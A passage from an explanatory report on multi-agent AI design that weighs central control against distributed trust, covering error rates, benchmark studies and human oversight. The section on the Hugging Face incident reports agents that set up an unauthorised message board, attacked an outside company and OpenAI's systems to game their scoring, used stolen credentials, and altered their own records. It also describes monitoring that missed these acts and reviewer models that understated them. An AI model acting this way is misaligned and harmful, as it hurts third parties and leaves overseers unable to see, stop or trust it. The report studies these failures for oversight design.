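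Microsoft calls the patterns "a diagnostic, not a progression", and advises firms to choose one according to how clearly they can define and test the work. But it also says in the same article that software moved through all four patterns in about four years and that other office work is now following within months, which suggests a progression. The article is Microsoft's own account, and it includes examples and survey figures but no comparison of results under each pattern.

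It also warns, more usefully, that accountability does not increase as firms delegate more work, so they have to expand their systems for review. Automated review grew fastest at the company that He and colleagues studied. GitLab's guidance, *Working with agents*, says that human review tends to erode under time pressure unless the workflow requires it, and that firms should widen an agent's autonomy only as far as they can verify its work. In the billing migration, the firm could set the software to block any change to invoices until a second engineer has written a review, and use tests to decide on the other changes. She would then have perhaps six changes to read instead of 40, and the agent could not change invoices without her review, even on a busy day.

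## Central control and distributed trust: which makes fewer errors

Suppose the firm with the billing program gives the migration to an orchestrator and four workers, and sets the software to block any change to invoices until a second engineer has reviewed it. The orchestrator directs all the work, but the firm does not have to rely on it alone.

Under central control, one party, human or AI, assigns the work, sees the results and can override them. Distributed trust spreads authority or checking over several parties, so nobody has to rely on any single one. The firm in this example uses some of each.

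### Two meanings of distributed trust

The phrase "distributed trust" has two meanings. In one, several agents divide the work and settle disagreements among themselves, with nobody in charge. In the other, a result is accepted only after someone who did not produce it has confirmed it. A system can have either without the other.

| | No independent check | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| One party directs | The orchestrator assigns the changes and alone decides when they are finished | The orchestrator assigns the changes, and a second engineer must approve any that affect invoices |
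| Peers decide | Five agents pick their own changes and agree among themselves that the work is finished | Five agents pick their own changes, and each change must pass tests that none of them can edit |

Agreement among the five agents may give the firm little more assurance than one agent's answer would. If they have read each other's arguments, they may all have accepted the same mistake. A check is independent only to the extent that the checker and the worker make mistakes on different cases. A second copy of the same model with the same instructions may well misread the same tax rule.

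### How errors add up

Suppose four workers each do one part of a job, each part has a 10% chance of being wrong, and one wrong part spoils the job. All four parts are right in 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of jobs, so about 34% are spoiled. A checker that finds and fixes 75% of errors cuts the risk for each part from 10% to 2.5%. The share of spoiled jobs then falls to 1 − 0.975⁴, or about 9.6%.

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, gives the general formulas. With *n* parts, an error rate of *p* for each and a checker that catches a share *d* of the errors, the chance of a spoiled job is

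1 − (1 − p)ⁿ without the checker, and 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ with it.

The formulas assume that errors in different parts are unrelated and that the checker is equally good at catching all of them. Banu uses them to compare a team that passes on its results without checking them with one whose central hub inspects them. The benefit comes from the inspection, so a peer, a person or a set of tests that caught 75% of the errors would help just as much as an orchestrator.

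The formulas also don't show that dividing the work causes errors. One agent that did all four parts, with a 10% risk in each, would also spoil 34% of jobs. A team adds errors of its own when agents fail to pass something on, such as the head of billing's instruction to leave the payment system alone.

Checkers can also introduce errors into correct work. If this checker spoils 5% of the correct parts, as the reviewer in the override condition did, 7% of parts end up wrong and 25% of jobs contain an error.

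Voting uses several agents differently, because they all do the same part and the majority decides. Take a yes-or-no question and three voters who are each wrong 10% of the time, on unrelated cases. The majority is wrong when two or three of them are, which happens in

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of cases.

If the three voters always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single voter, though the firm has paid for three. Most real voters fall somewhere between these perfectly correlated errors and fully independent ones. Suppose the three voters' errors are perfectly correlated in 30% of cases and independent in the rest. The majority is then wrong about 5% of the time. Two more voters of the same kind would reduce that to 3.6%, but adding more could never bring it below 3%. At that point, adding a voter who thinks differently helps more than adding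 another of the same kind.

When work is divided, correlation concentrates errors in fewer jobs. If the four workers misread the same rule on the same jobs, 10% of jobs contain an error instead of 34%, but all four parts of those jobs are wrong. A checker with the same misreading would catch none of these errors.

### A controlled comparison of five designs

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested how such designs perform on real tasks. They first reported 180 configurations in December 2025 and extended the study to 260 in 2026. Each configuration is one model working in one of five designs on one of six benchmarks:

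- A single agent does the whole task.
- Independent agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote.
- Decentralised agents discuss the task in rounds until they reach a consensus.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator splits the task, checks the workers' results and combines them.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its workers can also send each other messages.

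"Independent" here means only that the agents do not communicate. Nobody checks their work, so this design lacks the independent checks that distributed trust can provide.

Kim and colleagues gave every design the same prompts, tools and maximum total number of steps, so a single agent could take more steps than each member of a team. Without this limit, a team might do better just because it used more computation. The limit only roughly equalised computation, however. Centralised teams had almost the same success rate as single agents but only a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so they seem to have used more tokens overall.

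The table shows how often a single agent succeeded, and how much higher or lower a team's success rate was in relation to that.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Sequential planning | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |
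| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |

On the sixth benchmark, which consists of command-line tasks, independent agents gained 1.7% and centralised teams lost 19.2%. Hybrid teams gained 73.1% on financial analysis and lost 39.1% on planning, the smallest planning loss of any team. Across all results, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but performance varied greatly between tasks.

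The records of what the agents did suggest why. In financial analysis, one worker could study regulation and news, another could study a company's official filings and a third could study its operations, while the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent had to do all this in sequence and covered less. The planning tasks came from the video game Minecraft, where a single agent could make a wall in three steps: look up the recipe, put the stone in place and craft the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did anything necessary.

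Neither central control nor peer discussion was consistently better. Centralised teams did better on financial analysis and software repair, and decentralised teams did better on web research, workplace tasks and planning. The average success rate was 46.3% for centralised teams, 47.7% for decentralised teams and 46.6% for a single agent.

Kim and colleagues also counted particular kinds of error:

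| Error | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Numbers drifting by over 5% | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Leaving out needed context | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Misunderstandings between agents | None | None | 3.2% | 1.8% |

Centralised teams made the fewest errors of most kinds, but they did not complete more tasks than single agents on average. One likely reason is that coordination took effort away from the task. Centralised teams took 27.7 turns on average, decentralised teams 26.1 and single agents 7.2. Hybrid teams took 44.3 turns, and misunderstandings between agents rose to 12.4% because the agents had more ways to communicate.

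### Can anyone predict which design will work?

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their results and report that it predicts the best design for 87% of configurations not used to fit it, compared with 20% for guessing. They also suggest that once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks, adding more agents tends to make results worse.

The evidence for this threshold is weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. The threshold depends on the benefit of more agents shrinking as the single agent's score rises, an effect that was significant at first but not after either of two kinds of statistical correction. Kim and colleagues call the threshold their most robust finding because a different effect, that of the single agent's score itself, remained significant after both corrections. But that effect only means that tasks which suit a single agent also tend to suit teams.

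The 45% threshold fits most of the results. Single agents scored above it on planning and software repair, and every team did worse than they did. Single agents also scored above it on workplace tasks, but decentralised teams improved on their results by 5.6%. On command-line tasks, single agents scored well below the threshold, yet centralised teams still did worse. Whether a task divides into separate parts seems at least as good a guide to whether a team will help.

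The statistical model is better at ranking designs than at predicting how well each will perform. It accounts for 37% of the variation in success. A simpler version that uses only the strength of the AI model, the number of tools and the number of agents accounts for 36%, so detailed measurements of how agents coordinate add very little.

All nine AI models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, the strongest being GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken them. If the threshold is real, a team should now be a worse choice for many of these tasks, because a single agent succeeds more often than before. But firms give newer models harder tasks, and on those a single agent may again fall below the 45% threshold. Kim and colleagues checked their predictions on some newer models and found them fairly accurate, but only for web research.

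### What "error amplification" means

Kim and colleagues report that errors are amplified 17.2 times in independent teams, 7.8 in decentralised teams, 5.1 in hybrid teams and 4.4 in centralised teams. The first figure is easily misread as meaning that an independent team fails 17 times as often as a single agent.

That is impossible because a single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that failed every time would fail less than twice as often. Banu, working from the earlier version of the study, describes the figures as ratios of failure rates. According to the revised version, they are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on records of the agents' work.

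Kim and colleagues report that teams of agents actually fail roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. The average success rates they report imply slightly lower ratios, from 0.98 for decentralised teams to 1.18 for independent ones. Independent teams therefore fail somewhat more often than a single agent, and the other teams fail about as often as a single agent.

The amplification figures also did little to explain which teams succeeded. When the statistical model included other measures of coordination, amplification had no significant effect by itself, and its effect did not vary significantly with the number of tools. It seemed to matter more on tasks where single agents did well, but that result was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. Kim and colleagues gave each design a single amplification figure for all six benchmarks, so the figures cannot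 show that central checking helps more on one kind of task than another.

The figures suggest that a team without a checker spends much more effort dealing with the consequences of its own mistakes, but they do not show that central control makes a finished result four times as reliable.

### Anthropic and Cognition

In 2025 two companies that build agents published opposite advice. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that sends other agents to search for information in parallel. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, argued in *Don't build multi-agents* that agents make conflicting decisions when they cannot see all of one another's work.

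Much of this disagreement comes from looking at different kinds of work. Two agents can search different websites without affecting each other, but two agents editing a billing program can choose sensible but incompatible ways to store currency, leaving the program unable to add up an invoice.

Kim and colleagues' results partly support both companies. Teams helped most with research in company filings, as Anthropic's experience would suggest, and every team did slightly worse than a single agent at repairing software, as Cognition would expect. But web research, the task closest to Anthropic's system, gained almost nothing from an orchestrator and improved only with decentralised teams. The software result is also uncertain because each configuration was tested on only 20 problems.

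Anthropic reported that its multi-agent system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, which makes its account harder to interpret. A single agent given the same number of tokens could search for longer or try several times, so some of the multi-agent system's advantage may have come from using more tokens.

The Bun port shows how a team can write code despite Cognition's objection. Each copy of Claude could translate its own files because Sumner's guide had already settled the decisions that might have conflicted. The billing migration would need a similar guide before several agents could safely share the 40 changes.

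### Does discussion beat a vote?

A team of five agents calls the model at least five times, so it has more chances than a single agent to find the right answer, even if their discussion doesn't help. A fairer comparison is with one agent that uses self-consistency, which means answering the same question several times and giving its most common answer.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, compared teams of agents with single agents across 516 configurations from nine published studies, including a small part of Kim and colleagues' data. Teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they were no longer ahead when the single agent could answer repeatedly. Against alternatives with repeated answers or a comparable budget, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average and did not score higher 74% of the time.

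One of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, separates the effect of discussion from the effect of extra answers. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, five agents who debated were right 71.5% of the time, and a simple vote among five answers was right 74.7% of the time. The vote used the answers the debating agents gave before they read each other's, so a firm could have skipped the debate, spent less and been right more often.

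*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for teams designed by software. These teams consistently did worse than self-consistency, although they cost up to ten times as much, and much of their complexity was not useful.

Agents that work separately can be the least reliable team or one of the most reliable, depending on how their answers are combined. Kim and colleagues' independent agents did worst because the system joined their separate outputs together, mistakes included, whereas self-consistency does better by taking a vote.

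Majority voting works for questions with short answers, which make up much of the evidence in *PACE*, but not for open-ended work such as writing a billing program, where each attempt is different. For such work, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends comparing a team with a simpler arrangement, in which one more call to the model reads all the separate attempts and selects or combines them. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the average may be less favourable to teams than a random sample of studies would be.

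### When agents agree and are wrong

A person can use disagreement between agents to decide what to check. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested how discussion affects this signal, using 250 exam-style questions. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered each question and then debated it for three rounds in all.

The debate was about as accurate as self-consistency, which takes a majority vote of five separate answers (56.7% against 58.1%, a difference that could easily be chance). But the debating agents were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for the five separate answers. If a firm had a person review only the cases where its agents disagreed, then at these rates the person would never see 164 wrong answers per 1,000 cases after a debate, and 24 after a vote. The vote would also send the person more cases, many of which the majority had got right.

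A simple model of persuasion shows when discussion helps. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability *u*, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *v*. As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves, the agents' accuracy moves towards

u / (u + v).

If *u* is 30% and *v* is 10%, accuracy moves towards 75%. Agents who start at 60% rise to 66% after one round, but agents who start at 90% fall to 84%. The more accurate the agents are at the start, the better they need to be at telling good arguments from bad to avoid losing accuracy. For simplicity, the model assumes that an agent is no more likely to give way to four opponents than to one.

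Sajjadi Mohammadabadi identifies three conditions under which communication can do better than this: the agents have different information, they have an outside test that accepts good changes and rejects bad ones, or they make different mistakes. If all the agents have read the same documents, discussion cannot add information, though it may still help them use what they have.

Different information helps only if the agents share it. In another test, five copies of the same small model each received four shared facts that pointed to a wrong answer. Each also received two of six other facts, and those six together pointed to the right answer. A single copy that received all the facts was right 92.5% of the time. The five agents, after discussion, were right 18.2% of the time, which is worse than choosing at random among the four options. Every agent mentioned all of its own facts in only 6%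 of cases. A stronger model might share more, but giving one agent all the evidence is safer when it fits in that agent's context.

Using different models reduces correlated errors, but not always by enough to matter. The added models must also be accurate enough to be worth following. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama with Qwen 2.5 7B, another small model, their errors became less correlated, but voting improved accuracy by only 0.3 points. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. Decentralised teams gained two points, mostly because of their stronger members, while centralised teams scored 12.6 points lower than teams made up only of the strong model.

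For software, an outside test may be the most practical of the three conditions. Bun's existing tests were one example, and comparing old and new invoices would be another.

### Designs between the extremes

Most firms can choose an arrangement between an orchestrator that decides everything and agents with nobody in charge. Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested 15 settings that range from one to the other. At one end, a central controller planned the work, picked workers and reviewed their results. At the other, each agent decided whether to do a piece of work, split it or pass it to another agent. In between, a coordinator divided the task into parts and sent each part to one of these two systems, with a probability that depended on the setting.

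Peng and colleagues used the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B, throughout. They used five sets of reasoning problems and ran one set twice because the agents' record of earlier experience could come from different training problems.

| Problems | Fully central | Best intermediate setting | Fully decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 21.7% | 88.7% | 95.3% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 61.9% | 66.7% | 48.1% |
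| Professional knowledge (MMLU-Pro), other experience | 66.2% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| Professional knowledge (MMLU-Pro), related experience | 70.5% | 84.8% | 64.3% |
| Graduate-level problems (RBench-T) | 55.8% | 73.0% | 55.4% |
| SMFR | 24.3% | 41.1% | 4.2% |

An intermediate setting scored highest in five of the six cases, but Peng and colleagues warn that mixing the two kinds of control may not have caused the gains. In three of those five cases, the best setting sent all or nearly all the parts to one of the two systems. On SMFR, for instance, almost every part went to the central controller, and the score was still 17 points higher than when the controller received the whole problem at once.

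The more likely cause is the division of the work into parts, which the two extreme settings left out. This explanation is unproven, because the coordinator also changed how the system carried out the work and combined the answers. The 13 intermediate settings also had more chances of a lucky high score than the two extremes. That could explain the small gain in competition mathematics, but it is unlikely to explain the larger gains.

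Smaller parts also made results more consistent. When the coordinator delegated larger parts, scores varied 1.1 to 4 times as much between repeated runs, depending on the problems. Peng and colleagues suggest that an agent with a larger part has more choices to make, so small differences at the start can lead to different results. A firm that needs its billing migration to go the same way on the live program as on the test copy might accept a slightly lower average score for more consistent results.

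AWS's *Multi-agent orchestration*, guidance for Amazon's cloud customers, recommends another compromise, in which agents work independently and a central arbiter steps in only when they conflict. Each important agent also has a list of substitutes in case it fails. AWS warns that agents without an arbiter can block one another indefinitely when they need the same resource, and that a central coordinator running as a single copy can halt every agent if it crashes.

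This advice comes from a vendor, includes no comparison of results, and deals mainly with a different kind of failure. A second copy of the orchestrator protects the firm against a crash but not against a misunderstanding, because both copies would probably misread the tax rule in the same way.

### What changes when people join the team

Kim and colleagues, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, and Peng and colleagues all tested agents without people. Errors can be calculated the same way for any team, but the numbers used in the calculation can be very different when a person does the checking.

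The checker in the earlier example caught 75% of errors, no matter how many it had already seen. If a person checked the four-part job and caught errors at the 13.6% rate from Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts, 30% of jobs would still contain at least one error, compared with 34% without any check. The human catch rate in the experiment also fell during a session, so an orchestrator that catches fewer errors than a person at first may catch more by the 200th change of the day.

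People also have information that a benchmark leaves out. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the task included its goal and all the information needed to reach it. But only the head of billing knows the terms of the Canadian contracts. A design that asks her about them early could outperform one that scored higher in a test where no one needed to be asked.

A person may be a more independent check than another copy of the model because she learned about billing in a different way. That advantage shrinks if she reads the agents' explanation first and then looks for reasons to agree, or if five agents report a consensus that they reached only by persuading each other.

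The two approaches also differ in the resources they use. These studies measure turns, tokens and computing budgets, but not the time a person spends reading. Three agents that vote and flag their disagreements might use more tokens than an orchestrator that sends one short report, yet save an engineer an afternoon. Or they might flag so many minor disagreements that she stops reading them.

A design that makes slightly more errors could be the better choice if it lets people see what is happening, stop it and say who is responsible. To compare designs on errors alone, researchers would have to give similar groups of engineers the same migration under an orchestrator and under a group of peers, with the same outside checks in both. They would also need to count the engineers' time in the budget and run the test long enough for the engineers to get tired.

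## Central control and distributed trust: who can see, stop and answer

On many tasks, teams under an orchestrator and teams of peers make errors at similar rates. A firm choosing between them may therefore care more about how well people can oversee each kind. Four tests cover most of what an overseer needs:

- Can a person see what the agents are doing, as well as what they report?
- Can a person stop them in time?
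- Can a person correct the work, by redirecting the agents or undoing what they did?
- Can people say who is responsible for the result?

The tests depend on one another. A manager who cannot see the work doesn't know when to stop it, and an engineer who sees a fault but has no authority to halt the agents can only watch. Stopping in time means that

time to notice + time to decide + time to halt < time until the harm is done.

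If the new billing program sends invoices an hour after each change, a manager who reads the agents' report once a day fails this test, even if her stop button works instantly.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of exercises to measure its models' hacking skills. It meant each agent to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a message board that one agent had set up without permission, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, a safety research organisation.

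The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how their exercises were scored. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these 198 made up 93% of the exercises discussed on the board. Agents stuck on them looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. The attack could not have improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scoring didn't include the check they were trying to get around.

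| Date | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Some used a message board and reached the internet during training | One internal team noticed |
| 4–5 July | Their activity brought down an internal service | Security staff repaired it, but the leaders of that work did not know about the message board |
| 8 July | They set up a new board | No alert |
| 11–13 July | About 700 attacked Hugging Face | No alert |
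| 16 July | They were trying to get into OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced the intrusion |
| 19 July | They gained control of a research cluster | A security alert started an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI had begun stopping the runs | Staff connected the agents to the attack |

OpenAI owned the computers and could have switched the agents off at any moment, but it did not notice the attack in time to stop it. It took eight days to notice an attack that was over in three. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company was not aware of what its agents were doing. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and told the public three days later. The attack therefore came to light through an outside party with its own records and controls.

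OpenAI already had software that monitored agents' reasoning, but did not run it on these evaluations. The company says its current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind. The sighting in late May suggests a problem that better monitoring alone would not solve. Someone had seen the warning signs, but the people who dealt with the outage in July did not know what those signs meant. They repaired the service, which happened to wipe the board, and restarted the evaluations. The agents had a new board by 8 July.

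OpenAI accepted that the incident "should never have occurred", so its responsibility was clear to outsiders, but inside the company it was less clear who should have acted. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on which teams must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. In July the agents carried on by default. Now, after the most serious alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

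### An organisation nobody designed

The agents also organized themselves. One made itself a coordinator and, while active, sent roughly 10% of all the work assignments on the board. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to this coordinator. The agents adopted words for asking others to wait and for vetoing a plan, but they sometimes ignored these signals and got in one another's way.

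OpenAI's thousands of nominally separate agents were in practice a loose organisation with managers and recruiters. An overseer who checked each agent separately could have missed this, because a single agent's request for help looks harmless. To oversee a system of agents, a person also needs to see the messages between them, especially where there should not be any.

Some agents objected, including a few that left the board and one that vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. In one case reported by OpenAI, an agent hesitated because the action was unauthorised, then continued after another agent posted a go-ahead, though neither had the authority to give one. An agent's refusal is a weak check if the others keep working, so an agent that refuses also needs a way to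 alert a person who can stop them.

This setting was unusual because the agents had been told to hack, OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, and most of the activity came from an internal model that was more persistent than usual. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could make such behaviour over 100 times less likely, so an agent working on a billing program is much less likely to attack anyone. But two billing agents could still start leaving each other notes in a shared folder, and their supervisor would have the same trouble noticing.

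### Reading the record afterwards

Overseers can also miss what happened even when they have a full record. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They used about $400,000 worth of AI models to read the transcripts, and METR describes these readers as "often-unreliable". In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had at some point made the record show something other than what it had done. The cases METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out larger ones that were better hidden.

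The AI models used to review the agents' behaviour could also understate misconduct. A footnote quoted in a LessWrong comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* describes an agent that used stolen credentials and gave its work an innocent label. The model that summarised this did not make clear that the agent's behaviour was deceptive. A second model then suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the action. METR did most of its analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a minor part in the incident.

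OpenAI chose the dates, agreed to the seven questions the investigators could answer, and could remove unpublished information from their report. METR says the report notes any removal that mattered to its conclusions. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. One commenter on LessWrong refused to call the investigation independent, arguing that OpenAI could redact the report and that METR depends on OpenAI's goodwill for access to the next investigation. Another objected mainly to the small team and narrow scope. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders affected some of its judgement calls.

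Because OpenAI controlled the record, it also controlled what others could check. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR proposes that AI companies log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. That would distribute trust across organisations, even if each company kept central control of its own agents.

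### The case for central control, and its limits

If one orchestrator, whether or not it is an AI, gives every order, a firm can keep a single record of who was told to do what. It can also require all messages to go through the orchestrator, so that any other message between agents is a warning sign. A person can halt the work from one place, and the firm can name one manager to answer for the orchestrator.

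*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how agents should pass on work, points out that a central delegator has an overall view of the tasks but is a single point of failure. If the orchestrator misreads something or is attacked, the effects reach every worker. If it obeys an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a document, the attacker can misuse all of its permissions. A dishonest manager who controls the orchestrator could also misuse them, for instance to conceal that the firm has been overcharging customers.

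Overload is another danger. People can supervise only a certain number of agents, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that an orchestrator also has a limited "span of control" because it can run out of time or computing capacity. They suggest accepting a smaller span for sensitive work, even though it costs more.

Filtering is the least visible weakness. Suppose 40 agents produce 2,000 events a day and the orchestrator reports the ten it rates most important. The manager may read all ten carefully and still learn nothing about a fault the orchestrator misunderstood, because the orchestrator would have left it out. One LessWrong commenter worries about this at AI companies, where an employee may handle alerts from hundreds of agents through layers of summaries written by other models. The commenter is speculating about how such a job would work, but METR's overly kind readers give the worry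 some support. A manager can partly protect herself by also reading a few events chosen at random from the original record.

### The case for distributed trust, and its limits

Spreading authority makes it harder for one party to hide a fault or force a change through. If a change to invoices needs approval from both the agent's supervisor and an engineer in another team, an attacker has to deceive both. If one checker fails, another may still work. Hugging Face acted as that other checker in July, although it had not agreed to do so.

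A distributed design also spreads the evidence across agents. If five agents keep separate logs, each log may adequately explain one agent's work while nobody has an account of how the pieces fit together. A person has to reach all five agents to stop them. Responsibility can be scattered too, because each agent's supervisor can blame another part of the system. Several checkers built on the same model may also share its blind spots, which Tomašev and colleagues call a "cognitive monoculture".

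Most of these problems come from spreading the power to assign work. They are much smaller when a firm spreads only the power to check it. For example, an independent reviewer can reject invoice changes without running her own team of agents, and the manager can still stop everything.

### Caldeira and Banerjee's experiment

Few researchers have compared these arrangements directly. *Where Should Control Reside in Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems?*, a paper by Caldeira and Banerjee for a 2025 conference, compares three versions of a small system on the same 50 reading-comprehension questions. One agent classified the question, another looked up information and drafted an answer, and a third polished it. Under central governance, the system checked only the final answer. Under distributed governance, each agent checked its own output and retried if it fell short. The hybrid version skipped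 checks when it was confident in the information it had found.

| Measure | Central | Distributed | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Helpfulness | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Task completion | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Relevance of the answer | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Seconds per question | 22.0 | 102.4 | 20.9 |

The distributed version scored clearly higher on transparency but took almost five times as long. Quality was otherwise similar, and with only 50 questions, the small differences may be due to chance.

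Caldeira and Banerjee's own overview of the three designs gives a different ranking. It rates central governance "high" on transparency because its decisions leave a single trail, and distributed governance "medium to high" because people find it harder to follow across a whole system. The experiment measured something different, using an AI judge to score how clearly the agents explained their reasoning and use of tools. Agents that stop to check each step explain more, but this does not mean that a person could find a fault faster, and a clear explanation may still be wrong.

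The experiment therefore provides little evidence about human oversight, because no person supervised the agents or tried to stop or correct them. "Distributed" here means that each agent checked itself, which is not an independent check. Caldeira and Banerjee recommend distributed governance for high-risk work such as medical diagnosis, but they have little evidence for this. They also suggest adding human oversight and testing how the designs behave when something goes wrong. Such an experiment would be much more informative.

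### How authority passes down a chain

Most real systems of agents are chains. The head of billing instructs an orchestrator, which instructs a worker, which may hire an outside agent to convert addresses. Tomašev and colleagues note that each link may carry out any order that breaks no explicit rule, so a small misunderstanding can pass through many links before anyone questions it. If each handover preserves a given limit 95% of the time, the limit survives four handovers only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

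Under their proposal, an agent that passes on part of a task may pass on only the permissions that part needs, so the address converter could read addresses but not balances. For dangerous work, permissions would last only as long as the task and might need a person's approval. If an agent started to behave suspiciously, the system would cancel its permissions all along the chain.

The orchestrator is accountable to the head of billing for everything done beneath it, even when the worker is at fault. She need not inspect the address converter herself, because the worker checks it and signs a statement of what it found, the orchestrator checks the worker, and each passes the signed statements up the chain. Where a chain gets too long for this accountability to mean much, Tomašev and colleagues propose a "liability firebreak", a point at which an agent must either accept full liability for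 whatever happens further down or stop and ask the person at the top for fresh authority.

Nobody has yet tested the proposed design as a whole, and it has two weak points. First, a signature proves who made a statement but not whether it is true, so the result of a careless check near the bottom can reach the top with four valid signatures. Second, an AI agent can't be liable itself, so a firebreak only works if a company has accepted liability for the agent by contract and has enough money to pay for the damage. Without such a company, the only real option is the second one, to stop and ask.

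Cancelling an agent's permissions can also come too late to stop work already under way. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent that places an order while it has permission, but whose limit is cut while the order waits in a queue. If the program that processes the queue treats the order as already approved, it will carry it out anyway. Shajari proposes numbering each version of an agent's authority and comparing the numbers again at the moment of action, so that the program rejects an order approved under an older version. He tested this only in simulated trading, but the problem is general. For example, invoices that an agent has queued could still go out hours after a manager stops the agent.

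### Buterin's market of AIs

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a more radical form of distributed trust in his 2025 essay *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*. He wanted to use AI for large numbers of decisions without putting any single AI in charge. The mechanism has four steps:

1. People set the aim, and a human jury judges a small sample of cases with great care.
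2. Anyone may enter an AI, or a person working with one, that gives answers for all the cases.
3. Fixed rules compare each entrant's answers with the jury's on the sample.
4. The entrants that match the jury best earn rewards and have the most influence over the remaining cases.

One application is dividing money among open-source software projects according to how much each has contributed to the others. This may take thousands of judgements, far too many for a jury. Later in 2025 Buterin argued that if one AI handed out the money, people would hide instructions telling it to pay them. He preferred an open market of models in which anyone could trigger a spot check, to be decided by a human jury.

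The proposal uses human attention well because the jury considers a few cases carefully. This avoids the slide into automatic approval that happens when people answer hundreds of prompts. If one AI is biased, a rival can profit by matching the jury's decisions more closely.

Sampling works poorly for rare disasters, though. If one decision in 1,000 is harmful and the jury examines 100 at random, the chance that it sees even one harmful decision is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. Penalties can make up for some of this. Suppose that cheating on a case gains an entrant *g*, that the jury examines the case with probability *s*, and that an entrant caught cheating loses *P*. Cheating is a losing bet only if

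sP > (1 − s)g.

If jurors examine 5% of cases, the penalty has to be more than 19 times the gain from cheating. If they recognise only half of the cheating they examine, it has to be more than 39 times the gain. Entrants would need to put down large deposits, which would keep out small entrants.

Competing AIs also learn what wins, which may differ from what is right. The agents in the July incident worked hard to look legitimate to a scorer they expected to read their transcripts. A jury that reads polished explanations creates the same incentive. Competitors built on the same model may also make correlated errors.

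Buterin's examples are judgements, which people can revise before acting on them, whereas an agent might send an invoice that a jury meeting the next week can't recall. On the four tests, people see a sample, correct the system by giving new judgements, and have no obvious way to stop it partway through unless someone adds one. Responsibility for a bad decision could fall on the entrant, the jurors or whoever wrote the rules. Some central power remains, because someone has to choose the jury and the aim.

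### What Article 14 asks of overseers

European law sets its own version of these tests. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

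- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

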